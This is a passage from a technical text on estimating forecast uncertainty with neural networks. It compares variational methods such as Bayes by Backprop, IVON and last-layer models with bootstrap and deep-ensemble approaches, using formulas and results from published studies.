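The Bayesian argument for dropout already used variational inference, which looks for the simple distribution $q(\omega)$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under $q$ of $\log q(\omega)-\log p(\omega\mid D)$. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega\mid D)\big)=\log p(D)-\Big\{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\omega)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)\Big\}.$$

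Now $p(D)$ appears only in a term that doesn't depend on $q$. Making $q$ as close as possible to the posterior is therefore the same as maximising the expression in braces, which is the expected fit minus the divergence from the prior. A divergence is never negative, so this expression never exceeds $\log p(D)$ and is usually called the evidence lower bound.

The expected fit is best when $q$ puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, but the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals the prior.

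### Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, gives each weight a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of all the other weights. This independence assumption is called the mean-field approximation. To keep $\sigma$ positive, the method stores a number $\rho$ that can take any real value and sets $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$.

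Training requires the slope of the objective with respect to $\mu$ and $\rho$, but a weight drawn directly from a random number generator provides no such slope. Reparameterisation solves this by drawing a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ separately and setting $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. With $\mu=0.5$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1.2$, the weight is 0.62, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 would raise the weight by 0.012.

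One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a fresh $\varepsilon$ for every weight and compute the weights.
2. Compute the loss $F=\log q(\omega)-\log p(\omega)-\log p(D\mid\omega)$, whose average over draws is minus the evidence lower bound.
3. Find the slope $g=\partial F/\partial w$ for each weight by backpropagation, the standard way of computing slopes in a neural network.
4. With a small step size $\alpha$, update

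$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\left(g+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\mu}\right),\qquad \rho\leftarrow\rho-\alpha\left(\frac{g\,\varepsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\rho}\right).$$

The data influence the spread through the product $g\varepsilon$. If moving a weight away from its mean in either direction worsens the fit, the fit contributes a slope with the same sign as $\varepsilon$, so the product is positive on average and $\rho$ falls. The term $\log q(\omega)$ counteracts this because it decreases as $\sigma$ grows.

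To forecast, the forecaster draws $T$ complete sets of weights, runs the input through the network once with each, and collects the $T$ outputs. The outputs vary only because of uncertainty about the weights, so an interval for the outcome must also include the noise term in the likelihood.

### What determines each weight's spread

A rough calculation gives the size of $\sigma$. Let $h$ be the curvature of $-\log p(D\mid\omega)$ as one weight changes and the others stay put. High curvature means that a small change in the weight makes the fit much worse. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the objective is best at

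$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{h+1/s^2}.$$

Each training example adds to $h$, so the spread shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. If the data carry no information about a weight, $h$ is zero and the spread stays at $s$.

This is the main advantage over dropout, and it answers Osband's objection. In the earlier example of estimating the mean of outcomes whose standard deviation is 20, each outcome adds 1/400 to $h$. With a wide prior, the spread is 2.0 after 100 outcomes and 0.2 after 10,000, which agrees with the usual standard error. Dropout gave 4.7 in both cases.

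Experiments on trained networks give some evidence that the learned spreads are informative. Blundell and colleagues ranked the 2.4 million weights of a digit-recognition network by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set the lowest ones to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the test error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. Because the ranking also depends on $|\mu|$, the result doesn't isolate the contribution of $\sigma$. In a regression example with a noisy curve, the middle half of their network's forecast distribution widened beyond the data, while that of an ordinary network that also predicted its own variance became very narrow.

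### Costs and sensitive settings

Storing a mean and a spread for each weight doubles the number of parameters. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics*, a 2025 review, lists this as a limitation for large networks, because the extra parameters add little to what the network can represent. The random draws also make the gradients noisy. Blundell and colleagues tried averaging up to ten draws per step, and found each step about twice as slow as one with dropout.

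The choice of prior can determine whether the method works at all. Blundell and colleagues compared a single normal prior with a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one wide and one narrow. The figures are error rates on 10,000 test digits.

| Units per layer | Ordinary training | Dropout | Variational, normal prior | Variational, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
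| 800 | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1,200 | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the mixture prior and dropout are indistinguishable in the two larger networks. The normal prior did no better than ordinary training. Learning the prior's settings along with the weights made results worse, because the prior quickly adapted to the poor weights at the start of training and then kept the weights near those values.

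A prior that seems reasonable for one weight can make the whole network's outputs implausibly large. Foong and colleagues calculated that putting a standard normal prior on every weight of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units gives the output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, for data scaled to vary by about 1. They divided the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps the output at a sensible scale.

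The weight on the divergence term is just as delicate. Multiplying the divergence by a factor $\kappa$ changes the best spread to

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{h/\kappa+1/s^2}.$$

With $\kappa=1/4$ the network behaves as though it had four times as much data, and the spread roughly halves, from 2.0 to 1.0 in the example with 100 outcomes. An easy programming mistake is to average the fit over the $N$ examples but leave the divergence undivided, which amounts to $\kappa=N$. The spread would then be 20 regardless of the number of outcomes.

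Some researchers change $\kappa$ because it improves their scores. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024) kept the standard weighting in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* but acknowledged that others had found alternatives that can do better. Tuning $\kappa$ for accuracy also changes the width of the intervals, as tuning the dropout rate does.

### Two correlated weights

The formula for $\sigma$ holds the other weights still, and this causes trouble when weights are correlated. Suppose the exact posterior for two weights is normal, with variance 1 for each and a correlation of 0.9. The inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

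$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For an independent normal $q$ with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the divergence from this posterior is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{v_1}{0.19}+\frac{v_2}{0.19}\right)-\tfrac12\left(\log v_1+\log v_2\right),$$

which is smallest at $v_1=v_2=0.19$. This is the variance that each weight would have if we knew the other one exactly, $1-0.9^2$. The table gives the effect on nominal 95% intervals for the network's output, before adding any noise.

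| The output depends on | True variance | Independent approximation | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 0.19 | 61% |
| The sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% |
| The difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99% |

So the intervals can be too narrow or too wide, and in a linear model the forecaster can tell which to expect for a given input. A positive correlation of 0.9 between the weights arises when the two inputs moved in opposite directions in the training data. Such data determine the difference of the weights precisely but leave their sum uncertain. If the new inputs follow the same pattern, the forecast depends on the difference, and its interval is too wide. If both inputs rise together for the first time, the forecast depends on the sum, and its interval is too narrow when the forecaster most needs a warning.

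Outcome noise can mask much of the effect of underestimating the variance. If the noise variance is 10, the total variance for the sum should be 13.8, but the approximation gives 10.38, so a nominal 95% interval covers 91%.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) proves that the best independent approximation to any number of correlated normal variables underestimates their variances. It also underestimates the entropy, a measure of the overall spread of the joint distribution. In one family of cases, the entropy error per variable shrinks to zero as the number of variables grows, while every variance stays too small by the same factor. An approximation can therefore have nearly the right entropy per variable and still give intervals that are much too narrow.

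### Gaps in the training data

Foong and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They proved the limit described earlier on dropout's spread inside a gap, and a slightly looser one for independent normal weights, again in networks with one hidden layer. Let $a$ and $b$ be two inputs and $c$ a point between them. For certain lines, such as those through the origin with $c$ closer to the origin than either end,

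$$\mathrm{Var}[f(c)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(a)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(b)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both edges of a gap in the data, it can't exceed 0.14 inside the gap. A better optimiser or a different prior can't change this, because the limit applies to every independent normal distribution over the weights. The limit doesn't apply to the exact posterior. On a test problem with two clusters of data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a much larger spread between the clusters than at them.

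A second hidden layer removes the limit. Foong and colleagues showed how a network with independent weights can then produce any continuous mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$. One unit in the second hidden layer computes $m(x)$ and another $s(x)$. The output multiplies $s(x)$ by a weight with mean 0 and variance 1 and adds the result to $m(x)$.

Training didn't produce such solutions. Foong and colleagues measured the spread at 300 points along the line through both clusters, for networks of increasing depth, and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. The variational standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers didn't help. They also started training from weights that already had the right spread in the gap, and training removed it, so the objective itself must be part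 of the cause.

This mattered in practice when they used the spread to decide which data to collect. From a set of 11,934 measurements of ship engines, each network started with five examples and then added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the one whose prediction was most uncertain. With one hidden layer, the variational network ended with a test error of 0.94, against 0.15 when examples were added at random. (Always predicting the average would give about 1.) With four hidden layers, the two errors were 0.31 and 0.32. Choosing by uncertainty did help with exact inference in the infinitely wide one-layer network, where it cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

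Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defended independent weights for deep networks. They argued that multiplying independent weights across layers can produce correlated effective weights. In a small linear network with output $a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, the effective weights on the inputs are $ab_1$ and $ab_2$. Both are large in magnitude when $a$ is, so they are correlated even if $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent. They proved that three layers of independent weights are enough to correlate any pair of effective weights in a linear network.

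They also had a strong practical reason to avoid modelling correlations directly. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, and a full covariance matrix for them has about 50 million distinct entries.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how treating weights as independent affects the approximation to the posterior. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two normal distributions to one peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring correlations made the approximation much worse with one hidden layer, but the effect shrank quickly as layers were added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, published methods that ignore correlations were about as accurate as those that model them.

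All of these tests were classification tasks. For regression, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the predictions of a network with three hidden layers can be more uncertain inside a gap in the data than at its edges. They showed this in a single training run, with the balance between prior and data chosen from a wide range of settings, and the spread was still smaller than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. They agreed that the method "does not perform particularly well" on relatively small regression tasks. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) restates their case with the same reservation about gaps.

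Farquhar and colleagues objected that the limit weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, it allows the variance in the middle to be up to 1,024 times the average at the surrounding points. But the ship-engine data had 14 inputs, and the variational network still failed to choose examples from the clusters nearest the centre. Most forecasting problems are more like the regressions of Foong and colleagues than like ImageNet, so a forecaster should expect variational intervals to be too narrow in gaps in the data, even with a deep network.

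### Keeping some of the correlations

One way to keep correlations at low cost is to restrict the distribution to the last layer. Harrison and colleagues give every other layer ordinary fixed weights. These turn an input $x$ into a list of unit values $\phi(x)$, and the last layer's weights have a normal distribution with mean $\bar w$ and full covariance matrix $S$. The forecast distribution then has a formula,

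$$y\sim\mathcal N\big(\bar w^{\top}\phi(x),\ \phi(x)^{\top}S\,\phi(x)+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\big),$$

so its limits need no draws at all. In the two-weight example, unit values of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ would get the correct variances of 3.8 and 0.2. The training objective has a formula too, which removes the noise in the slopes that comes from sampling weights:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\left[\log\mathcal N\big(y_n\mid\bar w^{\top}\phi_n,\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\big)-\frac{\phi_n^{\top}S\,\phi_n}{2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}\right]-\frac1N\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

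The middle term penalises variance at the training inputs, more heavily when there is less noise. The added computation grows with the square of the last layer's width, but it is usually small compared with the computation for the rest of the network.

Harrison and colleagues compared methods on six standard regression datasets. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. They took some of the comparison figures from an earlier paper and copied its set-up as closely as they could.

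| Dataset | Fixed weights | Variational last layer | Bayes by Backprop | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.60 | 2.55 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.22 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Energy | 1.44 | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Power | 2.77 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Wine | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 5.14 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.82 |

Bayes by Backprop and dropout each do better on three datasets, but the larger differences, on Energy and Yacht, favour Bayes by Backprop. Applying Bayes by Backprop to the last layer alone does better than applying it to the whole network on two datasets, but far worse on Energy.

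A last-layer distribution can give higher uncertainty for an unusual input only if the fixed layers give that input unusual unit values. If they map inputs in a gap to values like those of the training data, $\phi^{\top}S\phi$ stays small. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, showed that standard training of last-layer models can badly underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce. Harrison and colleagues published a plot in which the interval widens inside a gap, but they had also used Bayes by Backprop in the earlier layers of that network. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) also objects that the forecast distribution is always normal, so it can't be lopsided or have heavy tails.

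*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) fits an independent variational approximation to each of many bootstrap samples and pools the results. The centres of the fits vary from sample to sample with the correlation between weights that each approximation ignores. With large samples and a correct model, the pooled variance is the true variance plus the variance of a single fit. The two-weight example would then give a variance of 4.18 for the sum, where the truth is 3.8, and 0.58 for the difference, where it is 0.2. Both are too large, which is safer than the 0.38 that a single fit gives for the sum. In a test where the assumed error distribution was wrong, ordinary variational 95% intervals had too little coverage, while the pooled intervals had close to 95%. The method needs a separate training run for each sample.

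### Training large networks

For years, variational training didn't work well on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, addressed this with an optimiser called IVON. It has almost the same running cost as Adam, the optimiser that most people use. At each step IVON draws one set of weights, computes the slope $g$, and estimates each weight's curvature as

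$$\hat h=g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

One such estimate is very noisy, so IVON keeps a running average $\bar h$ and sets $\sigma=1/\sqrt{N(\bar h+\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay. This is the earlier rule for the spread, with the curvature expressed per training example. IVON also uses $\bar h$ to set the step size for the mean, so calculating the spread takes little extra computation.

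Shen and colleagues used IVON to train a version of the language model GPT-2 with 773 million weights, and it predicted text slightly better than when trained with Adam. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 77.5%, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.066 to 0.022. These results remove much of the objection about computation and noisy gradients. But IVON still treats the weights as independent, so it doesn't fix the error in the two-weight example.

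### Recent forecasting results

*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies variational weights to Koopa, a time-series network, with between 0.2 and 22 million weights. On electricity consumption, the standard variational objective lowered the mean squared error from 0.128 to 0.123 but raised the mean absolute error from 0.230 to 0.238. The squared error varied between runs by about 0.018, compared with 0.0002 for fixed weights, so the small average gain is weak evidence of an improvement. Other recent work changes the model itself. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) describes BARNN, a 2025 network that draws new weights at every time step from a distribution that depends on the series so far.

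Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), working with the electricity company Hydro-Québec, report the fullest coverage figures in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*. They forecast series such as weather, electricity use and machine vibration by combining several encoders, networks already trained to summarise time series. They tried both Bayes by Backprop and a low-rank version that writes each weight matrix as a product $AB^{\top}$ of two thin matrices and puts independent distributions on their entries. The low-rank version has fewer parameters, and weights that share an entry of $A$ or $B$ become correlated, much as in the argument of Farquhar and colleagues. Every draw included the network's own estimate of the noise.

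| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage (points) | Mean squared error | Encoder parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank variational | 3.2 | 0.390 | 1.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.3 | 0.443 | 9.6 |
| Dropout | 4.9 | 0.389 | 4.8 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 6.1 | 0.396 | 24.1 |

Both variational methods came closer to nominal coverage than dropout did. Full Bayes by Backprop had a squared error about 14% higher than dropout's, while the low-rank version was as accurate as dropout. Encoders were also chosen separately for each method and dataset, so the table compares whole systems. The low-rank method's coverage was 89.0% when encoders were chosen by their uncertainty, but 82.3% when they were chosen by how closely their training data resembled the new series.

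Statnett's results were less encouraging. Its variational network had one hidden layer of 64 units and an asymmetric noise distribution whose shape depended on the inputs. The nominal 80% intervals covered 76% of the outcomes, with an average width of 180 megawatts. The shortfall in coverage could be due to chance, because outcomes within a day depend strongly on one another. The interval score of 308 is a more serious weakness. The decision trees did better, at 218, and using the cable's available capacity as the interval, without a model, would have scored 304.

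Part of the problem was the point forecast, which was off by 66 megawatts on average, compared with 49 for Statnett's tree-based model. Statnett suspected that averaging over the weights also contributed. Each draw of the weights gives a lopsided noise distribution, but mixing many draws gives a fairly symmetric one, which fits very poorly when the flow is often at a hard limit.

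## The bootstrap: the case for refitting on resampled data

In the bootstrap, the forecaster retrains the same network on many resampled datasets and uses the differences between the resulting forecasts to measure uncertainty. Unlike variational training, this doesn't require choosing a prior and a family of distributions for the weights, both of which affect the width of the interval.

### Treating the sample as the population

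Ideally, a forecaster would collect many independent samples of the same size, train a network on each and see how much the forecasts vary. In practice, the forecaster has only one sample. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses that sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it.

Write $f$ for the true mean outcome, $\hat f$ for the network trained on the original sample and $\hat f^*$ for a network trained on a resample. The bootstrap assumes that, given the data,

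$$\hat f^*(x)-\hat f(x)\quad\text{is distributed approximately like}\quad \hat f(x)-f(x).$$

The forecaster cannot observe the right-hand side, because $f$ is unknown, but can generate as many values of the left-hand side as computing time allows.

In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 outcomes, the means of the resamples have a standard deviation of about 2.0, which matches the usual standard error. With only four outcomes, the bootstrap gives about 8.7 instead of 10, because a few outcomes scatter less around their own mean than around the population's.

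The bootstrap also captures correlations between weights, without requiring the forecaster to specify a distribution for the weights. If the data determine the difference of two weights precisely but leave their sum uncertain, the refitted weights will rise and fall together, and the forecasts will reflect that.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared 100 bootstrap fits of a simple two-parameter model with 100 draws from its exact Bayesian posterior, and the two sets looked very similar. They also proved that the bootstrap and Bayesian measures of model uncertainty agree in large samples. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that only one setting of its parameters does so, and they conceded that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

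### Resampling pairs

The simplest version resamples whole observations, keeping each input with its outcome.

1. Draw $n$ input-outcome pairs at random, with replacement, from the $n$ original pairs.
2. Train a new network on them from fresh random weights, with the same settings as the original.
3. Forecast the quantity of interest and store the result as one draw.
4. Repeat $B$ times.

Resampling input-outcome pairs is valid when the pairs are independent draws from one population. It allows the noise to vary with the input, because each outcome stays with its own input. However, a resample can omit rare inputs. If only three observations come from public holidays, about 5% of resamples contain none of them, and a network trained on such a resample has to extrapolate to holidays from other days.

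### Resampling residuals

Another version keeps all the inputs and builds new outcomes for them.

1. Train a network $\hat f$ on the original data and compute the residuals $e_i=y_i-\hat f(x_i)$.
2. Subtract the average residual from each, so that they average zero.
3. For each input, draw one of these residuals at random, $e_i^*$, and set the new training target to $y_i^*=\hat f(x_i)+e_i^*$.
4. Train a new network on the pairs $(x_i,y_i^*)$, store its forecast as one draw, and repeat $B$ times from step 3.

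The residuals here go into the training targets, which is different from adding them to the finished forecasts.

This version needs the stronger assumptions that the original network is close to the true mean and that the noise has the same distribution at every input. In the earlier example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on quiet days and 3 on noisy days, residual resampling would give every day noise with a standard deviation of 2.2. One remedy is to divide each residual by an estimate of the noise level at its own input, then multiply it by the estimate at the input it is moved to. Another, the wild bootstrap, keeps each residual at its own input and multiplies it by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a random sign.

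Overfitting can also make the refits vary too little, because a network that has fitted half of the noise leaves residuals half as large as they should be. Neither version of the bootstrap works unmodified when errors are correlated over time, so forecasters resample blocks of consecutive observations instead.

*Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on five simulated problems with 20,000 to 100,000 observations, using 100 datasets for each. Nominal 90% percentile intervals contained the true mean 77% to 97% of the time with pairs resampling, but only 33% to 53% of the time with residual resampling, which scaled the residuals for changing noise.

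A likely cause is that residual resampling treats the fitted network as the truth. If the network has smoothed over a sharp peak, the new targets have no sharp peak either, so the refits have an easier function to learn and don't repeat the original error.

The figures need some caution, though. A 95% percentile interval always contains the 90% interval from the same draws, so its coverage can't be lower. On one problem with 20,000 observations, Madrid Padilla and colleagues reported that pairs resampling had coverage of 89% at the 90% level and 54% at the 95% level. So the two levels can't have used the same draws, and the results must have varied greatly between sets of runs.

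### Why a resample holds 63% of the observations

A particular observation has a chance of $1-1/n$ of being missed by any one draw. The $n$ draws are independent, so the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\;\longrightarrow\;1-e^{-1}\approx 0.632 .$$

The limit is a good approximation even for small samples. The exact figure is 65.1% for 10 observations and 63.4% for 100. When the sample is large, a resample omits about 37% of the observations and includes about 37% once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times.

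For a sample mean, the repeats do no harm because they make the resampled means vary by the right amount. A neural network usually forecasts better with more distinct examples, so training it on 63% of them lowers its accuracy. On each of eight simulated regression problems, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes found that bootstrapped networks had errors between 3% and nearly 40% larger than those of networks trained on all the data. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also found that resampling lowered the accuracy of ensembles in all its experiments.

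A forecaster can avoid part of this loss of accuracy by taking the point forecast from networks trained on all the data and using the resamples only for the spread. But the spread then comes from less accurate networks than the forecast does. Heskes used the missing 37% of observations to decide when to stop training each network, stopping when its error on them began to rise.

Random weights are an alternative to leaving observations out. Each observation's error in the training loss gets a positive weight $w_i$, with

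$$(w_1,\dots,w_n)\sim n\times\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

These weights average 1 and have a variance close to 1, as do the counts in an ordinary resample, so the spread of a simple estimate such as a mean is practically the same. Jain and Bates chose them for this reason and because they expected a network to learn more when it sees every example. But the gain may be small, because with either Dirichlet weights or resampling counts, a weighted average of $n$ observations is only as precise as an ordinary average of $n/2$.

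### Data noise and training noise

Two networks trained on identical data usually give slightly different forecasts, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. Bootstrapped networks differ because of this randomness as well as their resampled data. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024) showed in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* how the extra variation from training can make an interval too wide.

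Let $v_1$ be the variance due to the data and $v_2$ the variance due to training, and suppose the two sources are independent. A single network's forecast then has variance $v_1+v_2$. A common way to estimate this variance is to average the squared differences between the bootstrap forecasts and the original forecast. But the original forecast has its own training noise, so the average has expected value $v_1+2v_2$.

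If the data contribute a standard deviation of 3 and training contributes 4, the correct total is 5. The estimate would be 6.4, which makes the interval 28% too wide. Ben Arie and Gorfine instead measured the differences from the average of $M$ networks trained on the original data. With $M=100$ the estimate is 5.02. (The spread of the draws around their own mean is also 5, so the width of a plain percentile interval doesn't have this problem.)

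Ben Arie and Gorfine tested the correction on survival curves, which give the probability that an event such as death has not yet happened by each date. They trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples and 100 on the original data. They centred every band on a single network's curve and varied only how they calculated its width. In all five simulated settings, the bands contained the true curve too often when they measured the differences from that single network. When they measured them from the average of 100 networks, coverage came reasonably close to the nominal level. The correction doesn't help with bias, and coverage fell short by up to 8% when the network was not deep enough to learn the true curve.

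### The dispute with deep ensembles

If training is already random, a forecaster might do without resampling. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training about five networks on the full dataset, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's forecast is the average $\mu_*$ of the means, and its variance is

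$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2 ,$$

the average noise plus the spread of the means.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that resampling is useful for models that would otherwise come out the same every time. Neural networks can reach many different solutions without resampling, so leaving 37% of the training examples out of each resample brings no benefit. When the team tried resampling, performance got worse.

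Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, replied that diversity is not the same as uncertainty. All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same sample, so they share whatever errors its noise causes. In the extreme case where each member estimates only a mean from four outcomes, training brings them all to the same answer and the ensemble has no spread, even though the true standard error in the earlier example is 10.

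The same distinction matters for an average of $M$ networks, whose variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{data}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{M}.$$

Adding members averages out the training noise but doesn't reduce the data noise, which is the part that a deep ensemble doesn't measure.

Deep ensembles still often give reasonable intervals, partly because two errors offset each other. A deep ensemble leaves out the data noise, but it counts nearly all of the training noise, even though averaging has removed most of that noise from the forecast. Sluijterman and colleagues estimated both variances on four simulated problems. The last two columns below follow from their estimates for an ensemble of five.

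| Problem | Data variance | Training variance | Variance of the average | Spread of the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.91 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Concrete | 6.02 | 6.45 | 7.31 | 5.16 |
| Energy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |

On Boston the errors cancel almost exactly, but on the other three problems the ensemble's standard deviation is about 15% too small. The cancellation on Boston is a coincidence of the sizes involved, since an ensemble of 50 members instead of five would overstate the variance there by more than half.

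### Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles

Sluijterman and colleagues added the missing variance with a short extra round of training. Their default settings were five networks and 80 epochs (passes through the training data).

1. Train each network on the full dataset as usual, and save a copy after epoch 56.
2. Draw a new target for every training input from a normal distribution with the mean and variance that this network predicts there.
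3. Go back to the saved copy and repeat the last 24 epochs with the new targets.
4. Estimate the data variance as the average squared difference between each network's forecasts before and after retraining.

This is close to residual resampling, except that the noise is drawn from a fitted normal distribution. Retraining starts from a copy of the network saved late in training, so the network is likely to settle near the same solution as before, and the change in its forecast then reflects the new targets. The point forecast still comes from the original ensemble, so its accuracy doesn't drop. The procedure takes as much computation as 6.5 ordinary training runs.

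Sluijterman and colleagues needed to know the true function to test the intervals. They fitted random forests, which are averages of many decision trees, to eight standard datasets and treated the forests' predictions as the true mean and noise variance. They then simulated 100 new datasets from each and measured how often the 80% intervals contained their target at each test input, which checks conditional coverage as well as average coverage.

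The table gives the typical gap between actual coverage and 80%, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of their mean squared gap.

| Problem | Confidence: with retraining | Confidence: deep ensemble | Confidence: pairs bootstrap | Prediction: with retraining | Prediction: deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 28 | 33 | 42 | 15 | 19 |
| Concrete | 16 | 29 | 57 | 9 | 12 |
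| Energy | 20 | 26 | 61 | 9 | 11 |
| Kin8nm | 9 | 8 | 79 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval | 14 | 19 | 77 | 5 | 4 |
| Power | 29 | 35 | 57 | 3 | 3 |
| Wine | 9 | 16 | 29 | 10 | 12 |
| Yacht | 33 | 37 | 47 | 17 | 21 |

Retraining improved the confidence intervals on seven of the eight problems. For prediction intervals, the gain was at most four points, because outcome noise makes up much of their width and both methods estimate that noise in the same way. A forecaster who only wants prediction intervals would have to do 30% more training to get a modest improvement.

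The pairs bootstrap did so badly that the result is hard to believe. Its coverage typically missed the 80% target by 79 points, so the intervals almost never contained the true mean. On Kin8nm they were about 70% as wide as those from retraining, so width can't explain the failure, and they must have been in the wrong place at nearly every input. Losing distinct observations would tend to misplace them, but Madrid Padilla and colleagues lost the same share and still got coverage of 77% or more. Something particular to this experiment probably contributed.

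Large gaps also remain after retraining, and Sluijterman and colleagues traced them to bias. Their true function was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and a small network smooths over those steps each time it is trained. When they used a neural network as the true function instead, both methods improved and performed more similarly. For 90% confidence intervals on the Boston data, the typical gaps were 17 and 18 points.

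A further weakness is that the width of the interval depends directly on the amount of retraining, as it does on the dropout rate. Repeating none of the epochs would give no data variance, and repeating all of them would bring back the training noise. On Boston, increasing the repeated share from 10% to 40% made the confidence intervals 30% wider and reduced the typical gap from 34 to 25 points. The gap was still shrinking at 40%, the largest share tried, so the default of 30% was not the best choice there.

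### How much of the spread comes from the data

The objection to deep ensembles would matter little in practice if training noise were much larger than data noise. Jain and Bates found that training noise was larger in four classification tasks. They trained an ensemble on each of several reweighted versions of the data and split the total uncertainty into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. These ratios are probably too high, because averaging over a few seeds leaves some seed noise in the data part. For ImageNet, where each ensemble had only four networks, a rough correction lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.25.

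Sluijterman and colleagues got a different result for regression. On simulated protein data, the data variance was the larger part with fewer than 5,000 training examples and was still substantial with many more. It also shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, more slowly than the $1/N$ that theory predicts.

Dataset size doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since one of Jain and Bates's tasks had only 900 training images. The type of task and network probably matters too. Most forecasting problems are regressions with small or medium-sized networks, like those of Sluijterman and colleagues, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that data noise is negligible.

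### The cost of refitting, and cheaper versions

Percentile limits need many draws, and in the ordinary bootstrap every draw requires a complete training run. The 300 networks that Ben Arie and Gorfine trained would take twelve and a half days on one processor if each took an hour, as the crash-simulation networks did. Their method still needs far fewer runs than training a full ensemble of 100 on each of the 200 resamples, which would take 20,000. The runs are independent, so anyone with enough processors can do them all at once.

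Starting each refit from the previous solution can save training time, but *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) explains why this is invalid for ordinary networks. The refit tends to settle at the solution nearest its starting point, so its forecast still depends on observations that are in the previous resample but not in its own. The paper proposes a type of network whose training problem is convex, meaning that all local minima of the loss are equally good. The starting point then affects only the speed of training, but the forecaster has to give up the usual architecture.

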